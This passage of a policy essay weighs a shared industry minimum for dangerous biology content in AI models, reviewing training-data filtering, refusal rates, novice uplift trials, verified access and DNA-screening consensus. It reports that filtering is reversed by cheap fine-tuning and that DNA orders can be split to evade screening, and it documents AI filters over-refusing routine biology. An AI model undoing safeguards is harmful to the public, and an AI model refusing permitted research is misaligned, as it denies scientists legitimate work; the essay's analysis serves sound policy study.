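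The same paper reports a test of filtering on protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences as chatbots learn patterns in text. A team that included researchers at SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In the strictest version of the filtering, they removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from the training data. The resulting models were worse at predicting missing parts of viral proteins but performed almost the same on other proteins. The effect was larger in larger models.

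The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on viral proteins, which restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. Wei (2025) had earlier said it was unclear how well filtering biological models works against determined people who fine-tune them, and these results largely support that doubt.

Filtering became harder to reverse as the models grew. Reversing it took roughly 30 to 80 times as much computation at 3 billion parameters as at 150 million, and the authors think the computation required could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. They trained each model only once, so the trend is uncertain. Their estimate also leaves out the work of finding the data. Viral protein sequences are mostly public, but texts that teach dangerous laboratory skills may be harder to collect.

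*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tests a newer method, which trains models on filtered text but interrupts the training every 50 steps to make them worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The paper uses medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and measures how much medical text an attacker would need to bring each model's predictions back to the level of an unfiltered one. For a model with about 1 billion parameters, the attacker needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. For the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, the attacker needed only three times as many as after filtering alone.

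These ratios are promising, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text originally used to train the model. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack well beyond that point, the model lost its advantage on medical questions over one trained with a finer filter, which removes individual words and phrases. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a large, modern model or on dangerous biological content.

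A cost of tens of dollars would deter few people who know how to fine-tune a model. Filtering may still stop novices who can only download and run a model, and developers' lower biological thresholds mostly concern novices. But a single skilled person could restore the missing knowledge and publish the resulting model for novices to download. Filtering therefore seems more useful for slowing the spread of dangerous help than for letting open-weight developers meet a minimum permanently.

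Filtering also makes mistakes in the definition harder to correct. Google could tighten Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards after release. Between May and July 2026, its refusal rate on BioTIER's risky prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5% as new blocks took effect outside the model. An open-weight developer that discovers a missing topic after release can fix its next model but not the copies people already have.

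### Would a minimum raise standards or cap them?

Supporters can also argue that a shared minimum would stop developers from loosening their rules to win customers. A virologist whose questions keep being refused may switch to a rival's model. The stricter company then loses a customer, and the public gains little protection because the virologist gets the answers anyway. Each company therefore has a reason to loosen its rules, even if all of them would prefer that everyone be strict. A minimum removes that reason if rivals comply, but only for the content it covers.

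There isn't much evidence that such a race is under way. Newer models generally refuse more risky prompts than their predecessors, although no common rule requires it. After release, Gemini 3.1 Pro became stricter between May and July, while GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell by 15 percentage points and Grok 4.20's by 12. Marshall and colleagues do not report the companies' reasons. Competition may explain the decreases, but the companies may also have decided that some of the earlier refusals were unnecessary.

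For all of these models, the share of *harmless* prompts answered changed by no more than about 2 points. Gemini became much stricter while remaining almost as helpful to ordinary users, at least on this test. GPT-5.5 and Grok became more permissive without a similar increase in answers to harmless questions, most of which they already answered.

Commercial pressure probably also varies with the content. Very few paying customers need help evading DNA order screening, so a company loses little by refusing to give it. But many legitimate researchers need methods for engineering viruses, and a company that refuses those questions could lose business. A minimum limited to the narrow catastrophic tier would therefore do little to reduce this pressure. Extending the minimum to dual-use research would do more, but developers would find that harder to agree on.

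A clearer advantage of a fixed minimum is that it specifies what to withhold regardless of what rivals release. If companies instead judge each new model against what is already available, as Meta did with its coding model, one permissive release can help to justify the next.

The opposite worry is that a minimum tends to become the maximum. A developer that meets the agreed standard can call itself responsible, and may then find it hard to justify the cost of doing more. Suppose the developers of models A, B and C agree on a minimum that covers only topics 1 to 6, the most dangerous. If they keep their other restrictions, the number of topics on which people can get answers falls from three to zero. But if all three drop every restriction that the minimum doesn't require, people can get answers on topics 7 to 10, so the number rises from three to four, although these four are less dangerous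 than the original three.

If the shared minimum covered only BioTIER's highest-risk tier, Anthropic could comply with it and still let its models answer the 149 dual-use prompts for any user, not only verified scientists.

No shared minimum for biological content exists yet, so there is no record of how developers behave under one. Anthropic's strictest models already refuse far more than its rivals' models do, so its strictness evidently doesn't depend on an industry standard. This is mild evidence against the worry that a minimum would lead stricter developers to relax their rules. A minimum could still give a company under financial pressure a respectable reason to do so.

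If a strict developer relaxed its refusals, the number of prompts that at least one model answers might hardly change, because more permissive models already answer most of the prompts it refuses. The added danger would come from the quality of the answers, since the strictest models in BioTIER include some of the most capable. SecureBio's public tracker could reveal part of this change, because it reports how often each model refuses across both tiers and would show a drop in refusals even if the developer still met the minimum.

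## Would withholding this information reduce the risk, and what would it cost science?

A shared definition is worth having only if a lack of information is a real obstacle to people who want to cause harm. Sceptics argue that it is a minor obstacle, because an attacker also needs practical skill, materials and a laboratory, and can find much of the information elsewhere. Withholding information also hinders biologists when a model refuses their legitimate questions.

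### Whether text is the obstacle

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes misuse as a series of steps. An attacker has to form an intention, settle on an idea, turn it into biological data such as a genome, make a living agent from the data, grow and test it, and release it. A chatbot's text helps mostly with the early steps, and no harm follows unless the attacker also completes the later ones. The paper cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials.

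Peppin and colleagues also argue that the risk from a model should be measured against what people can already find online. They reviewed four studies in which people used chatbots to plan attacks on paper. The first, from 2023, had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether a search engine would have served as well. RAND's study had 45 participants and OpenAI's had 100. Both compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet, and neither found a statistically significant advantage. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but published too little detail for readers to judge whether the uplift was significant.

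These studies tested models that are now several generations old, and Peppin and colleagues accept that the results do not rule out a larger effect from more capable models. Several of the paper's contributors worked at Cohere and Mistral, which develop language models.

SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises a New York Times report in which biosecurity experts described detailed and alarming answers from chatbots. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio disputes this reasoning, saying that typing a question and getting all the information put together is starkly different from searching for the pieces yourself and probably failing.

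Whether withholding information reduces the risk depends on the content. Refusing to repeat a fact from the first page of search results protects almost nobody. But if the useful facts are spread over dozens of specialist papers, finding and combining them may be most of the work.

Restricting information can reduce the risk even when an attacker faces other obstacles. Suppose a would-be attacker has a 50% chance of finding a sound plan, a 10% chance of obtaining the materials and a 5% chance of succeeding in the laboratory. If these chances are independent, the overall chance is 0.25%. A restriction that halves the first chance also halves the overall chance, to 0.125%, however small the other two are. Sceptics can fairly reply that the risk was small to begin with, and that halving either of the other chances would reduce it just as much.

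The difficulty of obtaining materials also changes. SFist reports that people can buy synthetic DNA commercially and outsource parts of the laboratory work. But the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* headline in Homeland Security Newswire.

### How hard the practical skills are to learn

The strongest sceptical argument concerns *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the virologist Michael Imperiale warns that making a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. Such experiments often fail, and a textbook can't teach someone to work out why one failed and what to change in the next.

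In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (SecureBio, October 2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak object that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic skills, such as pipetting or keeping samples sterile, within days under supervision or within weeks alone, while learning to carry out a whole protocol takes weeks to months and diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, so a lack of expert judgement would not stop every attacker.

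The evidence cited to show that ordinary people can learn the basics includes the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, an annual competition to engineer biological systems, and the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022. But most of those students had teachers, equipment and colleagues, which a lone attacker might not have. The more important claim is that basic skills are enough for an attack, which nobody can safely test directly. As Steph Guerra of RAND says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), "you can't test biology end to end".

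The essay also distinguishes manual skill from judgement that experts could put into words but usually don't. A chatbot can't supply manual skill, although laboratory robots may eventually make it less necessary. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, lists operating such robots as an ability relevant to biosecurity. But a good enough chatbot could supply the unwritten judgement, for example by suggesting why an experiment failed.

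### What happened when novices tried the work

Researchers can study part of the question with harmless substitutes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial tested the help they could give more than the help the public would receive.

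The core sequence had three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that researchers use to carry genes. Together these model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff assessing the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

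| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (not statistically significant) |
| Completed the cell culture task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (statistically significant) |
| Success on a typical task, estimated after the trial | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

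The nine completions in the first row are far too few to tell whether AI helped, hindered or made no difference. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its rate would have been 7.8%, above that of the other group. The interval is therefore very wide. The data are compatible with anything from AI reducing the chance of completion by three-quarters to AI making completion more than two and a half times as likely.

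Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the completion rate they observed, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that combined results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The interval around that estimate includes 1, which would mean no effect, although the estimated probability that AI helped at least a little was 85.5%. Because they ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance.

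The upper end of the interval is more informative, suggesting that mid-2025 models probably did not make novices more than about 2.6 times as likely to succeed at such a task. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, also concludes with some confidence that the effect was not large.

Other results are consistent with a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. But people who used the models more did no better at that task. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, as one would expect if seeing a technique matters more than reading about it.

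The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so even the people who finished had not shown that they could complete the whole process alone. It also excluded trained scientists. Hong and colleagues suggest that AI may help experts more because they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio helped fund the trial, and each had a representative on its advisory board, but neither had authority over the design.

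### Whether newer models would help more

Models have looked far more useful in tests on a computer. Luca Righetti, who worked on the trial, recalls in a post for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse.

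The ratio is large, but the scores behind it are low. According to Thinking A.I.des' *Novice Uplift?*, a blog critique of the study, accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so novices with AI still got most of the problems wrong. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which means the novices failed to get the better answers the models could give. On SecureBio's virology test, Hindustan Times reports average scores of 22% for human experts, 28% for novices with AI and 55–61% for recent models working alone.

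A reanalysis of the laboratory trial suggests that wrong advice was part of the problem there too. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) describes how SecureBio and RAND reviewed participants' chats and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. The original coding implied that 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right DNA fragments. Only 12 then made the correct product, so a lack of hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle.

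But many of the 56 had ordered several fragments, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, only 33 people used the right fragments in their last attempt, and four of those used the wrong assembly method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original coding.

The true rate for novices is probably lower than 41%. People who chose the right fragments and method may also have been more careful or capable, so correct advice might not have brought the others to the same level. Even so, the reanalysis weakens the claim that hands-on skill explains the trial's result. A model can choose fragments without hands-on work, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. They expect future trials to find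 a larger benefit.

Newer models still make many mistakes in this kind of work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) tests how well models plan complete DNA assembly workflows. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and failed to solve 14 of 50 protocol tasks even with ten attempts at each. The paper finds that models rarely fail because they lack basic knowledge. They can carry out many of the separate steps but don't reliably combine them into a working plan, so the paper recommends that experts check every protocol. A novice given ten different plans, one of them correct, may have no way to tell which it is.

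Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. The evidence so far supports withholding expert-level troubleshooting more than withholding individual facts from published papers. Such troubleshooting is improving, and novices can't easily find it elsewhere. There is still no scientific consensus on the size of the risk, as the Stanford microbiologist David Relman told The Irish Times.

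### What refusals cost biologists

Biologists have described several refusals that hindered ordinary work. A researcher's blog post, *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), recounts a test from September. Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist at the University of Birmingham, wrote a question about a way of removing human cells' DNA from patient samples, which makes it easier to find microbes' genetic material. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, gave an answer that Quick graded at 75%. He gave 85% to answers from two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's answer took three and a half minutes and cost five cents, twice as much as Opus 5.5's refusal.

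This was one question with one grader, so it doesn't establish which model is best at biology. But the refusal protected nobody, since anyone could get a good answer elsewhere for a few cents. The same blogger found Claude's filters inconsistent. In one week, an earlier Opus model refused a question about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses.

Refusals can also hinder work during an emergency. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon recipes*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention researchers' work with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. It adds that OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to have the company's models refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public-health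 workers and drug researchers rely on them.

A biologist may also get an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal. According to The Irish Times, Anthropic's leading model, Fable, passes most biology and chemistry requests to the older Opus 4.8. This is less restrictive than refusing, but it keeps biologists from using the newest model for most questions in their own field.

*BioSecBench-Refusal*, a test of AI agents by Wintermute and colleagues, gives a more systematic measure of how common these problems are than individual cases can. An agent can fail a whole task if a filter blocks any one step. Fourteen specialists adapted the test's 61 routine tasks from published research and invented its 46 hazardous ones. In one routine task, a researcher wants to design molecules that bind to a snake toxin, as someone developing an antivenom might. In one hazardous task, the request looks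 like ordinary protein production, and only the attached sequence file reveals that the protein is toxic.

The researchers ran every task three times on 16 configurations, each pairing one of ten models with software that lets it use tools. The configurations refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the tasks with hidden hazards, and Claude Opus models were the strictest on both. Nearly all the configurations refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, so they would score below zero on Youden's J, a statistic on which a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0.

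This result is partly due to how the tasks were written. The routine tasks were full of words such as "pathogen", which can set off a filter, while the hazardous tasks avoided them. An ordinary mix of laboratory requests would probably produce fewer mistaken refusals, and a careless attacker would be easier to catch. The specialists also didn't claim that every routine task was perfectly safe, and some developers may have good reasons to refuse a few of them.

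Most refusals in the test came from the providers' separate filters, before the model had examined the task. These filters blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, while the model declined 4%. Refusal rates on the two kinds of task had a correlation of 0.91 across configurations, which suggests that the filters were reacting to wording more than to the biology.

Wintermute and colleagues hope that models will do better if they reason about the biological data first. When asked to judge whether a task was safe instead of carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5–19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% before. But GPT-5.5 also rejected more legitimate work. In one configuration, it rejected 20% of the routine tasks itself, on top of the 40% that the filter blocked. The numbers are small because the filters stopped so many runs early, but they are little evidence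 that more reasoning has yet solved the problem.

BioTIER's results are more encouraging. Marshall and colleagues conclude that models can refuse dangerous questions more often without also refusing more of the harmless ones. The two findings are compatible because an agent works with data files and technical language, and a filter has many more chances to intervene in that work than in BioTIER's single questions.

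### Verified access and its weaknesses

The usual proposal for reducing this harm to science is verified access. A developer checks who a researcher is, where they work and what they need, then places fewer restrictions on their account than on public accounts. Wintermute and colleagues agree that a consumer chatbot and a controlled platform for verified life scientists should not have to meet the same standard.

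OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already have programmes of this kind. The Irish Times reports that the companies vet users before giving them access to advanced capabilities, and monitor account activity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes building on pharmaceutical companies' existing protocols for handling dangerous biological material. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab may offer another route. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Google DeepMind will look to provide trusted access to its Gemini and specialised science models.

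Amodei's idea suits large companies with biosafety staff, but oversight varies greatly elsewhere, and start-ups, universities and community laboratories may have much less of it. Rules about who can access stored samples also don't necessarily cover what employees ask a chatbot. Accepting only well-supervised institutions would exclude many legitimate scientists, but accepting everyone with a university address would make the check weak.

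Approval also applies to an account rather than a person, and colleagues may share a password or someone may steal it. The problem is worse when scientists use a model through another company's software, because the developer may not know which of them sent a request. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a case in which the requests came through a platform that many scientists shared. Anthropic cut off the researchers but could not determine their intent.

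Intent is the hardest thing to verify, because a qualification doesn't show what someone plans to do. The US Department of Justice concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. He would presumably have passed any check on his identity, employer and expertise. Verified access also relaxes the rules for trained people, who may be better than novices at turning a model's advice into working experiments. Defenders of verified access can answer that trained people already have much of the knowledge and equipment they need, so refusing them would prevent less harm than refusing novices and hinder science more.

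Developers could reduce these risks by approving individual projects instead of whole accounts, and by checking whether later requests fit the approved project. A vaccine researcher could then ask about one family of viruses without gaining access to everything else in the restricted tier. But each check takes time, and if approval takes weeks, many researchers will use an open-weight model such as DeepSeek, which requires no application.

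A shared definition could make verification less burdensome. If every developer restricted the same dual-use material, one approval could be valid for all their models, and a researcher wouldn't have to apply to each company separately. But shared approval would also make mistakes more dangerous, since one stolen password or wrongly approved applicant could unlock every participating model.

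## How could a minimum definition be written and agreed?

Developers can share restrictions, or approvals for verified scientists, only if they sort biological content by the same rule. Governments and scientists have sorted dangerous biology for decades, but for other purposes, such as controlling exports, reviewing experiments and checking orders for synthetic DNA. Few of their rules would work on a chatbot's answers without changes. The effort to define dangerous DNA still shows how competing companies can agree on a rule while disagreeing about some cases.

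### Six kinds of definition

Two harmless questions show how the available definitions differ. A history student asks why Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. A laboratory trainee asks why a polymerase chain reaction (PCR), the standard way to copy a piece of DNA, keeps producing fragments of the wrong length. Only the history question mentions a closely regulated pathogen, but a useful definition would let a model answer both.

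| Basis of the definition | What it sorts | History question | PCR question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Listed pathogens and toxins | Restricted | Answered |
| Experiment | Research with specified effects | Answered | Answered |
| Biological function | What a gene or protein does | Not covered | Not covered |
| Type of data | Datasets used to train AI | Not covered | Not covered |
| AI capability | What a model can do | Not covered | Not covered |
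| Graded topic | The subject and detail of a request | Answered | Answered |

Agent lists are the simplest to apply. The US government keeps a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, called select agents, and regulates the laboratories that hold them. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments, keeps similar lists for export controls. Two people can easily agree on whether a text names a listed agent, but a filter based on these lists would block the history question because it contains the word "anthrax".

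An agent list would also miss many dangerous questions. Marshall and colleagues tagged the BioTIER prompts that concern an agent on the US or Australia Group lists, which were 174 of the 398 risky prompts. The tag applies to 82 of 249 prompts (33%) in the narrow catastrophic tier and 92 of 149 (62%) in the dual-use tier, so an agent list would catch a smaller share of the most dangerous prompts than of the less dangerous ones. The specialists decided how many prompts to write about each agent, so these shares reflect how much of the danger they see in methods that aren't tied to a listed organism, rather than what real users ask.

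Definitions by experiment focus on what a scientist is trying to do. In 2004, a committee of the US National Research Council listed seven classes of experiment that deserved review before they began, including experiments that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a pathogen spread more easily. From 2012, US policy on dual-use research combined the two approaches by covering work that involved any of 15 listed agents and might produce any of seven effects. An executive order of May 2025 defines "dangerous gain-of-function research" by seven outcomes. The definition covers work on any infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease, if the work could have significant consequences for society.

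Neither harmless question describes such an experiment, so a model could answer both. But governments wrote these rules for reviewers who can read a whole research plan and question the scientist, while a chatbot may receive only one sentence of it. The rules also cover some valuable work, since vaccine researchers need to know how viruses escape immunity, and they leave out dangerous help that involves no experiment, such as advice on avoiding the checks on DNA orders.

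A definition by biological function classifies a gene or protein by what it does, whichever organism it comes from. For example, the anthrax bacterium's gene for lethal factor, a toxin component, is dangerous, but its genes for ribosomal RNA, which every cell needs, are not. Godbold, Ternus and colleagues argue that a non-viral sequence should count as a concern only if published research has shown that its closest match has a harmful function. This would exclude most of a pathogen's genes. But the two harmless questions contain no sequence, so the definition cannot classify them. Even for DNA, function may not be enough. *ADAPT*, a 2026 paper on detecting AI-enabled biological threats, argues that a stable definition must also take account of the organism and the potential for weaponisation.

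The Biosecurity Data Levels proposal sorts biological data into five levels, from 0 to 4, by how much training on them would add to an AI model's dangerous abilities. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, the policy article in *Science* that sets out the proposal, recommends restricting access to a narrow set of pathogen data. According to Lawfare, the levels draw on laboratory biosafety levels and genetic privacy rules. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that most biological data would stay open and that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework. According to the *Science* article's abstract, however, the researchers endorsed an earlier appeal for data controls, which the proposal develops.

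Data levels would help a developer decide what to leave out of training, but they don't determine which questions a finished model should answer. Jaime Yassif of NTI regards it as an open question whether data controls should cover only data linked to human pathogens or a broader set. The most sensitive data may also be urgently needed in an outbreak. The blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this problem for the early weeks of the pandemic, and a minimum definition of dangerous text would have to address it too.

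Other proposals define the danger by what an AI system can do. Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues have argued that tests of biological AI models should prioritise abilities that could lead to harm on the scale of a pandemic. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) summarises NTI's managed access framework, which similarly bases access to a biological AI tool on the tool's level of risk. Developers can use such definitions to decide which systems need strong safeguards, but not to decide whether to block a question about PCR.

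BioTIER's graded topics were designed for that decision, and its harmless tier includes both historical discussion of biological weapons and core methods such as PCR. But the same subjects also appear in the restricted tiers. All three tiers have a theme on the history of biological weapons or their testing, and these themes differ mainly in technical detail. The principles of diagnostic PCR are classed as harmless, while using PCR to measure how much of a pathogen is in a sample falls under a dual-use theme. A trainee's question about how to interpret a PCR reading from an infected sample could fall under either, and the short theme descriptions don't make clear which.

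Graded topics are therefore the best of the six as a starting point for a minimum definition, but they need written rules for cases that fall between themes. An agent list can still serve as an extra label, as it does in BioTIER. Data levels could guide the filtering of training data.

### How DNA companies reached a shared definition

Companies that make DNA to order have faced a similar problem. Governments and industry bodies expect them to look for sequences of concern (genetic sequences that could contribute to harm) and to check the customer when they find one. Under US guidance from 2023, a sequence is of concern if its closest match is to a regulated agent, unless the same sequence also occurs in an unregulated organism. The guidance also recommends covering other sequences known to contribute to disease as soon as practical. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* criticises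 official definitions for vague wording that leaves the judgement to companies.

Beal and Alexanian (2025), in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, explain that companies have reason to oppose strict, enforceable rules until someone specifies which sequences are acceptable. A cautious company may lose customers who consider their orders harmless, while a permissive one may face penalties if a regulator later disagrees. Advisers asked the US government for such guidance as early as 2006, but Beal and Alexanian know of no government in the United States, Britain or the EU that is building the necessary database.

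Screening companies, DNA manufacturers, policymakers and scientists therefore formed the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC) in 2024 to write the definition themselves. Its method grew out of a trial described in *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* (Wheeler, Bartling and colleagues, 2024). The trial ran sequences from a group of viruses, a bacterium and a group of fungi through four screening tools with different databases and methods. The tools gave the same result as each other for every viral sequence, and flagged 99.87% of them. They gave conflicting results for 11.1% of the bacterial sequences.

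The tools conflicted in only 1.7% of the fungal cases, but in nearly five-sixths of the cases without conflict, they neither flagged the sequence as dangerous nor confidently cleared it. A low conflict rate can therefore reflect uncertainty rather than agreement. Anyone who measures agreement about dangerous text would need to give reviewers a "don't know" option and report how often they used it.

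The consortium then applied the method to about 1.1 million sequences from controlled pathogens and toxins, their uncontrolled relatives, common laboratory organisms and engineered DNA (Alexanian, Beal and colleagues, 2026, *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*). Four tools screened every sequence, and a fixed rule combined their results.

| Verdicts of the four tools | Category |
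|---|---|
| At least one flags the sequence and none clears it | Flag |
| At least two clear it and none flags it | No flag |
| None flags it and at most one clears it | Optional flag |
| At least one flags it and at least one clears it | Disputed |

The tools agreed on whether to flag 80.5% of the sequences, and 4.4% were disputed. Flagging was optional for the remaining 15% or so, mostly because too little is known about them. An earlier count by the industry's working group, cited by Beal and Alexanian, found 76.4% agreed and 5.1% disputed. By either count, companies could apply a common rule to most sequences without resolving every disagreement first.

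These totals overstate how well the tools agreed about dangerous material, because the uncontrolled relatives were easy to clear. Among sequences from the controlled pathogens and toxins, agreement was only 52.8%, and 8.5% were disputed. The rule also defines agreement loosely, since one tool can put a sequence in the "flag" category if the other three are undecided. Several tools can also agree on a wrong answer. Alexanian and colleagues acknowledge that the tools' results have no inherent authority and treat them only as a first draft.

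### Writing the rubric and testing against it

To improve on that draft, the consortium wrote a rubric, a set of rules for deciding whether to flag a sequence. Any member can point out a gap and propose a change. The proposal must give reasons, cite scientific literature and show which sequences would change category. Members discuss it until every significant technical objection has been answered, an approach borrowed from the engineers who set internet standards. They then get a week's notice of a vote, which stays open for a week.

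In 11 months, members made 23 proposals. They adopted 17 in time for the first version in September 2025 and five later, and one author withdrew a proposal after technical criticism. Eighteen of the 22 votes were unanimous, and the other four each had one vote against, over a minor concern. The moderators called a vote only when they believed that members had already settled their arguments, so the near-unanimous votes don't mean that agreement came easily.

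Members next looked for sequences in the test collection whose category conflicted with the new rubric. For example, after deciding that ribosomal RNA genes were harmless, they moved those that had been placed in other categories. The number of disputed sequences fell by 44.3% among controlled viruses but by only 10.7% across the whole collection, which would take the overall disputed share from 4.4% to about 3.9%.

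The consortium had concentrated on viruses that could cause a human pandemic, which explains much of the difference. Viral disputes may also be easier to settle because they were more often about classification, such as whether a relative of a dangerous virus should count as high-risk, and one such decision can settle many sequences. Disputes about bacteria were more often about what particular genes do. Disagreements about text probably resemble the bacterial ones, because reviewers would have to judge how useful a piece of information is. The 44.3% is therefore an optimistic guide to how quickly AI developers could resolve their disagreements.

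Companies can also test their tools against the shared collection. The makers of the participating tools accepted the revised categories and updated their products to match. The AI equivalent would be a developer retraining its filter after a group of specialists reclassified a type of question.

Beal and Alexanian propose enforcing the standard only where experts agree. A company would have to flag sequences agreed to be dangerous and could safely sell those agreed to be harmless, but a regulator would not penalise its decisions on disputed sequences. The disputed category also gives companies time to adapt. If scientists discover that a gene thought to be harmless helps to make a toxin, the consortium can mark it as disputed while companies change their systems, then move it to the flagged category.

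### What the NIST comparison adds

A separate test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) shows how closely screening tools can agree on clear cases. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) describes how six tools screened 999 DNA fragments, each 200 letters long, without access to NIST's labels. Half the fragments came from genes linked to disease in regulated bacteria and viruses, and were chosen because they appeared unique to regulated organisms. The rest came from bacteria and viruses not known to infect people.

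All six tools agreed with NIST on 923 fragments. Each tool caught at least 95% of the dangerous fragments and classified at least 97% of the whole set correctly. A majority vote of the tools would have classified every fragment correctly. But NIST had deliberately chosen unambiguous cases, so the result is weak evidence about the sequences on which specialists disagree.

The disagreements over the 76 remaining fragments had identifiable causes. Two dangerous fragments were unique to a regulated virus when compared letter by letter, but the proteins they encoded also occurred in unregulated viruses. The US guidance didn't specify which comparison to use. Another fragment came from a gene that one database lists as contributing to disease but one tool treated as part of ordinary metabolism. Of the 33 harmless fragments that at least one tool flagged, 17 came from a common laboratory strain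 of *E. coli*, which has dangerous relatives. An earlier version of one tool made many more errors, but the tool matched the others after its makers took part in the effort to reach consensus.

Under NIST's proposed passing scores, a tool would need to catch 95% of dangerous fragments and classify 75% of all fragments correctly. On a test with 200 fragments of each kind, a tool that caught every dangerous one could wrongly flag half of the harmless ones and still pass. Laird and colleagues gave priority to catching dangerous fragments because a false alarm only leads to further checks. But a chatbot that refused half of all harmless biology questions would be close to useless to a biologist, so a standard for AI would need a separate limit on refusals of harmless questions.

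### Where text differs from DNA

The DNA tools can compare each order with a reference database. They can still disagree, as the NIST fragments showed, but they all examine the same string of letters. Text is harder to compare because the same instructions can be written in almost entirely different words, while nearly identical paragraphs can differ in the one detail that makes a method work.

Context also matters more for text than for DNA sequences. A ribosomal RNA gene is harmless whoever orders it, but a description of how to grow cells, which is routine in a vaccine laboratory's manual, could be the last piece of information someone needs for a dangerous plan when it comes up in a long conversation. A definition that covered only single answers would miss this, but it would be much harder for two reviewers to judge whole conversations in the same way.

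DNA customers can also split a dangerous sequence into harmless-looking parts and spread them across several orders. The consortium is developing tests for this evasion. Software can at least try to join the pieces and compare the result with a known genome, but there is no comparable reference for the combined answers of several chatbots.

Uncertainty about classification is also less reassuring for text than for genes. Alexanian and colleagues observe that genes too poorly understood for a risk assessment are probably also too poorly understood for anyone to misuse readily, so leaving them unclassified adds little risk. But specialists may disagree about how to classify a text because they understand it well and can see that it would help both a vaccine researcher and an attacker.

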